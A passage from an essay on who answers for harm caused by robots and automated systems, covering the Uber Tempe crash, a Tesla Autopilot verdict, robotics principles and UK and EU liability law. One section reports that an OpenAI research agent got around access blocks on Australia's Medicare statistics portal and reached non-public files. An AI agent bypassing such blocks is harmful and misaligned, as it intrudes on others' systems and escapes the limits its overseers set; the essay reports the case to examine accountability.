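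Arizona required almost nothing of Uber. The governor's 2015 order allowed tests as long as someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct it if necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. The state therefore never asked Uber how it kept its drivers attentive. Officials couldn't have known about the discarded positions, but they could have asked about the drivers. California already required companies to apply for a permit and train their drivers. Arizona wasn't alone, though, since 21 states still had no rules on such tests in June 2019.

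### What the Board found and whom the prosecutors charged

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency, and it attributed all three failings to the company's "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

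This ranking makes the crash look more like one person's fault than the rest of the report does. Seven of the report's 19 findings criticise Uber's design or management, and two concern Vasquez's inattention. The ranking also depends on taking Uber's software as given and treating the driver's failure to watch it as the cause. If one instead expects drivers to be inattentive at times, the cause is a test programme that depended on their attention.

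In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had a conflict of interest. The NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture eight months after her decision.

Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, they charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, while Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports. Under the agreement, the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

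### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names outcomes like this one after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if she had little control over it. In the words of EPIC, a network of ethnographers, this protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

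The idea is older than the Tempe crash. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) applied it to airline pilots, who are legally responsible for an aircraft even while software controls nearly everything it does. When something goes wrong, they may take the blame for a system they only partly controlled. Elish suggests that this can happen by accident as well as by design.

Vasquez fits the description in some ways. She had no influence over the classifications, the suppressed braking or the decision to remove her colleague, yet she is the only person convicted. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Tempe operation that May. But the people who made the decisions never had to defend them in a criminal court.

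She fits less well because she did control the phone. The NTSB calls her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which makes it sound as if the machine caused it. Complacency can explain why a driver's attention wanders after 73 uneventful trips, but it is a weaker excuse for watching television. The show began streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she didn't turn to it out of boredom with that trip, although she may have learned from earlier trips that she would get away with it.

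The Arizona State Law Journal asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly. She needed to do so only because she had looked up so late. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds, which is enough for most people to brake. Expecting an instant response would be unreasonable if the alert had been her only warning.

The case would have been a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone if Vasquez had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, as she told investigators. The tablet's records did not match her account. Uber required drivers to record unusual events on the tablet, and since there was no longer a second person in the car, they had to look away from the road to do it. Herzberg could therefore have died in exactly the same way while Vasquez was doing her job. Blaming Vasquez would then have been plainly unfair, but she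 might still have been blamed because she was the nearest human.

As things were, Vasquez deserved some blame, and so did the managers. Blame isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide between them, so her guilt doesn't reduce theirs. The idea of the moral crumple zone is therefore most useful in this case for criticising where the investigation of guilt stopped, and it gives no good reason to acquit her.

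### A jury divides the fault

A civil jury can find both a driver and a company at fault for the same death, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that only McGee was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

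In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami attributed 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. McGee, like Vasquez, was distracted by a phone and received most of the fault, but the punitive damages made Tesla liable for far more than its third of the compensation. The case is an imperfect guide to Tempe because McGee was a customer using a commercial product, whereas Vasquez worked for the company testing the car. If anything, Uber had more control over its driver than Tesla had over McGee.

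### An executive answers for an AI agent

There was no safety driver to blame when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. OpenAI had assigned an internal model to research medical spending. The statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked the agent from some of the information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent may have disregarded a rule, but its behaviour alone can't establish that.

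It is easier to assess what people at OpenAI did after the breach than what the company could have foreseen about its agent in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, reports that the company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, at least four weeks after learning of the breach, by emailing a public inbox for security tips. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later.

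On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Chief executive Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anybody. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This counts in OpenAI's favour, but it also shows how much the public depended on the company to report itself. At the time of the hearing, the government was considering whether the hack had broken Australian law and whether to make such reports compulsory. It now plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

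The hearing achieved a good deal of accountability, but it did less to trace decisions to individuals. When the committee asked why OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers directly, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as answering that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation". That explains why the email went to a technical inbox, but not who decided to send it there.

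## Rules addressed to makers instead of machines

The software in Uber's test car was following its instructions when the car hit Elaine Herzberg. Arizona had almost no rules for the people who chose those instructions and sent drivers out alone. Some roboticists and lawmakers want to fill gaps like this by writing rules for the people who design, sell and use robots. These rules can be vaguely worded, because their readers can ask a lawyer or a safety engineer what they mean. But they are of little use unless outsiders can find out who has to follow them and whether those people did.

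### Three laws for a robot and the people around it

Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, an expert on automation safety at Ohio State University, published three "laws of responsible robotics" in 2009. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the website of the rescue-robotics centre CRASAR, Murphy recalls a researcher telling the press that a robot met Asimov's First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was avoiding sources of heat, which include people. Murphy insisted on three laws that mirrored Asimov's to make a point, but she agreed with Woods that anyone who really wanted laws would do better to start over.

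Murphy and Woods's first law forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the "human-robot work system" (the machine and the people who work with it) meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They make whoever deploys the robot responsible for safety, rather than the robot itself as in Asimov's First Law, because robots can't reliably recognise people or their intentions and because the law treats a robot as a product. They expect a safety plan, checklists, a recorder for investigators, and safe behaviour when the radio signal fails. They also reject the excuse that an accident was unpredictable, because designers know that some disturbances will occur even if they don't know which.

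This reasoning is too broad to be a test of blame, but it gives designers a reason to prepare. They can program a robot to stop when it loses its signal without foreseeing the particular thunderstorm that causes the loss.

"Highest standards" is about as vague as "never harm a person". But it resembles the reasonable-care rule, which Hart thought suitable when the right precaution depends on the situation. A company can spend months working out what the standard requires of a kitchen robot, and a court can later correct the company's interpretation, whereas the robot has only a few seconds to apply a rule before the child takes the cup.

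The second law is that "a robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles". According to Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), the law assumes that robots will have a limited grasp of orders, so designers should have them respond to a suitable set of orders from a limited number of people. A robot could ignore a hacker, and if somebody exceeds her authority, it could refer her to her superior. In Asimov's story, the bullies could order Andrew to take himself apart because his Second Law made no such distinctions.

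The third law requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can also hand over control smoothly and that the first two laws take priority. Woods gives the example of a robot near a ledge, which shouldn't drive off it or have to wait for a distant operator to notice the danger. But someone who needs the robot to go over the ledge must be able to take control and send it there.

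A transfer of control takes time, because the person has to understand the situation before she can act. If an operator needs eight seconds and the robot keeps moving at half a metre per second, it has to alert her at least four metres before the edge. It would be safer for the robot to stop, show her what it has detected, and stay where it is until she confirms that she has control. Uber's car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the impact. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which situations require a transfer and how much warning each one needs. Murphy and Woods don't always want the human to make the final decision. In an aircraft, software may have to overrule the pilot when she has too little time to react.

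Two of these three laws still have "a robot" as their subject, though only people can comply with them. If a robot obeys a stranger, the second law doesn't make clear whether the designer broke it by failing to build in any roles or the owner broke it by failing to set them.

### Five principles from a British research council

In September 2010, the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities brought together engineers, lawyers, artists and social scientists, including Winfield. The group put its principles online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, later published them formally. Shortened and reworded, they are:

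1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law as far as practicable, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use processes that ensure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Their makers shouldn't deceive vulnerable users, and anyone should be able to tell that a robot is a machine.
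5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the principles, describes the first three as corrections of Asimov's Laws. The exception in the first principle would allow Arkin's armed drone. The third leaves the robot's protection to its owner, and the group deleted a phrase that would have let owners or manufacturers equip robots for self-defence, for instance with a built-in taser.

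The group had a practical reason for claiming that robots are "simply tools". Bryson reports striking agreement among the academics that robots' greatest moral hazard was their charisma. People identify with machines so eagerly that a company or a government could present the robot as the responsible party. For example, a manufacturer might say that its robot had "decided" to give the child tea, and some customers would accept that explanation.

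Calling the robot a tool means that it can't be to blame, but doesn't settle who is. A person swinging a hammer chooses what it hits, whereas nobody in the household chose to give the child hot tea. Boden and colleagues partly recognise this difficulty. They write that designers may have to think ahead because robots can learn, that users may make robots do things the designers didn't foresee, and that owners sometimes have to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot to play with a child.

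For the fifth principle, the group compared cars with pets. The UK has a register of the person responsible for each car, but nobody has to register as the owner of a dog or cat. They thought the car model suited robots better, at least for those that roam outdoors or work in places such as schools and hospitals. Alternatively, every robot could come with a searchable online licence naming its manufacturer and the person who acquired it. Several people could still share the liability, but an injured person would know whom to approach first.

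The commentary on this principle goes too far when it adds that if a robot malfunctions and causes damage, "a human will be to blame". A register can show whom to ask or sue, but not that anyone was at fault.

The group didn't intend the principles as strict laws. They later became part of BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, but the standard is only guidance, so a company that ignores it doesn't automatically break the law.

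### How the European Parliament read Asimov

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation on robots. The Parliament held that nobody can convert Asimov's Laws into machine code and that they "must be regarded as being directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots". An earlier draft adopted this reading only "until such time, if ever" that robots become self-aware, but the final version dropped that condition.

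Some of the Laws produce odd duties when applied literally to manufacturers. It makes sense to forbid a manufacturer to injure people, but not to make it obey any human's orders, and the Third Law would require it to protect its own existence. The Laws would need rewording, perhaps as "design the robot so that it doesn't injure anyone". Somebody would still have to decide what counts as an injury, but that person would now be an engineer whom others could question.

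The voluntary code for engineers attached to the resolution is easier to apply. Under the code, engineers should, for example, promptly disclose dangers to the public and give a robot a model of which actions it can reverse. A robot can take a cup of tea back down from a high shelf, but it can't undo the burn if the tea spills on a child.

Unlike the British group, the Parliament argued that the more autonomous robots become, the less they can count as simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user, and that the ordinary rules might then fail to identify who should pay. It asked the Commission to consider two remedies. Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove the damage and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it, but not that anyone had been careless. Under a "risk management approach", liability would fall on the person able to minimise the risk and deal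 with its effects.

The Parliament also wanted a trainer's responsibility to increase with the robot's autonomy and with the length of its training. This would be a strange way to assign blame, because a trainer may be less able to predict a robot that learns more for itself. As a way to decide who pays for damage, it could encourage professional trainers to check their work, but it would be hard on a family that had spent a year teaching a robot their household preferences.

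The long-term options included a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. The principles of UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, instead call for a ban on attributing responsibility to robots. Winfield includes these principles in Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018). An electronic person could pay only with money that somebody had given it or that it had earned for somebody. Its legal status would therefore work much like insurance, with the added danger that its owner might owe nothing once the robot's money ran out.

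### Whether a named person has any control

One objection to relying on a register is that the person it names may not have control over what the robot does. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that it may be hard to identify a robot's exact task within a complex system of agency. A hospital robot might carry medicines chosen by a pharmacist, along a route set by a scheduling program, to a nurse who has to check them. If a patient receives the wrong dose, the person on the register may have influenced none of these steps. She could become a moral crumple zone, like the operator who signs for a mission in Arkin's design.

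Defenders can reply that the law can assign duties in advance and choose ones that the named person is able to carry out. A safety manager cannot guarantee that a robot will never scald a child, but she can have it tested with hot liquids, read every injury report, and withdraw an update that seems dangerous. She controls whether she carries out these duties, even if she cannot control whether a particular accident happens.

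This reply is convincing only if the manager has the authority, time and information to do the job. If she can advise against a release but not stop it, naming her as responsible mainly protects the people who overrule her. And if she does everything her role requires and a child is scalded anyway, she owes the parents an explanation but doesn't deserve blame.

*ARC*, a preprint from the company Wybe Labs that has not been peer reviewed, makes such duties very specific. It proposes a permit for one robot to do one kind of task at one site, with a named responsible person. In its example of a robot working fairly independently in a care institution, the permit would stay provisional for at least 400 supervised hours. During that time, the robot's behaviour could require no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. A good record in an institution wouldn't count towards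 a permit for a private home.

The named person would then know what to check, which is an advantage over a general promise of safety. But a difference of one intervention in 400 hours is weak evidence about rare injuries. Wybe Labs calls its thresholds informed proposals and does not claim to have found the best values.

### What an ethical black box can answer

Nobody can explain an accident without knowing what the robot did. The European Parliament wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic behind the machine's decisions. In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state, which could include its decisions and motor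 commands.

After the scald, part of the record might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Seconds after the order | Record |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | order received: drinks for everybody |
| 240.0 | cup temperature: 78 °C |
| 243.2 | person ahead: adult, 61% certain |
| 243.4 | safety check: passed, minimum certainty 60% |
| 244.1 | gripper opens |

The record shows that the heat sensor worked, that the robot classified the four-year-old as an adult, and that the safety check relied on this label. If the entry had been "child, 97% certain" and the check had still passed, investigators would examine the rule or how the software applied it. They could also compare the recorded times to see whether an adult had any chance to intervene.

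The record doesn't show why the vision software mistook a child for an adult. Engineers would have to run further tests, and might still not find a clear answer. The record also can't show who set the minimum certainty at 60%, or whether the company had received complaints about the same error. Investigators need emails, test reports and interviews for that, and blame depends mostly on such evidence.

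If a learned model made the decision, any explanation it generated for the record might bear little relation to the computation that produced the decision. A formula like RoboGuard's is more useful because investigators can run it again.

The recorder also raises a privacy problem in a home, where it might store pictures of everyone who asks for a drink. Boden and colleagues recommend keeping personal data only for a limited time. That period would have to give a family time to notice an injury and ask for the record before the manufacturer can delete it.

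### A company behind every self-driving car

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the named responsible party a legal role. Before the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving, a company, often the manufacturer or software developer, has to become its "authorised self-driving entity". The company must be of good repute, in good financial standing and capable of meeting its obligations. Its main duty is to ensure that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. The government must write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

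The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. She is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, so she commits no driving offence if it runs a red light, but she remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. The car may issue a "transition demand" for her to take over within a set period. Her immunity ends with that period even if she hasn't touched the wheel. The law therefore depends on the smooth transfer of control that Murphy and Woods wanted, because a user who gets too little warning could lose her immunity before she understands the danger.

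The Act wouldn't have protected Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe. Under its definition, a vehicle isn't travelling autonomously if a person is monitoring the road in order to intervene immediately, and that was her job. Companies can still test cars that way, and their safety drivers don't get the immunity.

The user's immunity doesn't make an engineer guilty of running the red light either. The regulator can fine the company or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It is a crime for the company to give false information about safety or to withhold it, and a more serious one if somebody dies or suffers serious injury as a result. If the software made a mistake and the company was honest about it, there may be no crime. Victims don't need a conviction to be compensated, because under an Act of 2018 the insurer pays them first and can then claim the money back from whoever is legally responsible.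 The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, as the NTSB does in the United States.

The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The immunity applies only to authorised vehicles, so under that plan it will protect nobody before then.

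### Liability without fault in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products and has a much wider scope than the British Act. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products from after 9 December, and the old law covered only those from before that date, so neither would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) removed the gap in May.

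Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, found in June that many were not making progress. Victims in some countries may therefore have to wait longer before they can rely on the new rules in an ordinary lawsuit.

The European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, and its preamble says this includes AI systems, even those that customers use only through the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied as part of a business. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Manufacturers must pay for injuries caused by a defect, no matter how careful they were.

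The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. A court must presume a defect in some circumstances, for example if the manufacturer refuses to disclose that evidence or the product obviously malfunctions. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive lists machine learning as one source of such complexity and says victims need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make their case harder. The manufacturer can still try to rebut any of these presumptions.

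The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims that depend on fault. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year.

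Claims that depend on fault therefore remain largely a matter of national law. If a robot photographs somebody in the shower or refuses to serve people of one religion, the breach of privacy or the discrimination doesn't by itself create a claim under the product directive, so the victim would have to use another law, without the help that the AI Liability Directive might have given.

### The scald under the professional principles

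Suppose the robot that served the tea belongs to a family in Lyon who bought it new in the spring of 2027. An American company built the robot and installed another company's AI model, and a Dutch firm imported it. A parent told the robot to bring everybody something to drink, and it scalded the four-year-old.

Murphy and Woods's first law would have required the manufacturer to check before the sale whether the robot and an ordinary family were safe together, including by testing it around children and hot liquids. The second would have required the robot to respond to a four-year-old as a child, even though she was part of "everybody". The third would have required a smooth transfer of control, and an alarm as the cup tipped would have come too late for that. If the robot wasn't sure about the cup or the person, it could have left the tea on a high counter and called an adult.

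The British principles would also require safe design, and would let the parents find out who was legally responsible for the robot. But if the register worked like the one for cars, it might name the parent who had bought the robot. She had a duty to supervise her daughter, but no control over how the software recognised children. The online licence would be more helpful, because it would also name the manufacturer.

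Neither set of rules entitles the child to any money. Her lawyer can still use them as evidence of what careful designers do, though a court wouldn't have to follow them.

### The scald under the directive

The child's lawyer has a strong argument that the household robot was defective, because the public can reasonably expect such a robot not to hand a scalding drink to a small child. The European Union wants courts to consider the foreseeable behaviour of children when they assess foreseeable use. A warning in the manual wouldn't make an unsafe robot safe. If the manufacturer argues that the robot learned this behaviour after the sale, the lawyer can cite the principle that a company whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm.

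The manufacturer is liable for the whole robot, including the AI model. The model's developer is also liable if the model was defective and made the robot defective. Because both companies are outside the EU, the child can also claim from the Dutch importer. Each of them may have to pay her the full amount and then recover a share from the others. A contract between the manufacturer and the developer can't reduce what she receives. The developer avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the robot's design or from the manufacturer's instructions, and a warning like the one in Google DeepMind's model card might help it to prove that.

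The vague order doesn't reduce her compensation either. Under the European Union's rules, a court may lower it if the injured person, or somebody they are responsible for, was at fault. A four-year-old isn't responsible for her parent, so the parent counts as a third party, and his carelessness doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to her. National law may still allow the manufacturer to claim a contribution from him. If the parent had carelessly grabbed the cup and scalded himself, the court could have reduced his compensation.

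The manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. What its own engineers knew doesn't matter. The manufacturer would struggle to use this defence for a kind of error that outside researchers had already measured in published tests.

Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question that depends on what caused the scald. The table assumes that the robot was defective and that no other defence applies.

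| Cause | Must the manufacturer pay? | Does anyone deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Managers knew about the error and sold the robot anyway | yes | those managers |
| Nobody thought of testing the robot with children | yes | probably the people who planned the tests |
| One faulty heat sensor got through a careful inspection | yes | probably nobody |
| The heat sensor had a flaw that nobody could have discovered | no, unless national law excludes this defence | nobody |

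In the third case, the company pays even though it did nothing wrong. The European Union describes liability without fault as a fair way of sharing the risks of modern technology. That is a better reason to make the company pay than pretending that an engineer was careless. In the fourth case, the family may have to bear the cost. The directive lets member states compensate victims through special funds when nobody is liable, but doesn't require them to.

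The right to an explanation is weaker than the right to money. The child's lawyer can ask the court for the robot's records and the company's test results. If the company refuses to provide them, the court will presume a defect, which gives the company a strong incentive to comply. But the company can accept that presumption and pay without disclosing its files. It can also ask the court to protect its trade secrets, or offer the family a settlement before the case begins. The parents would have the money for their daughter's treatment, but they might never learn whether anybody had tested the robot with a child.
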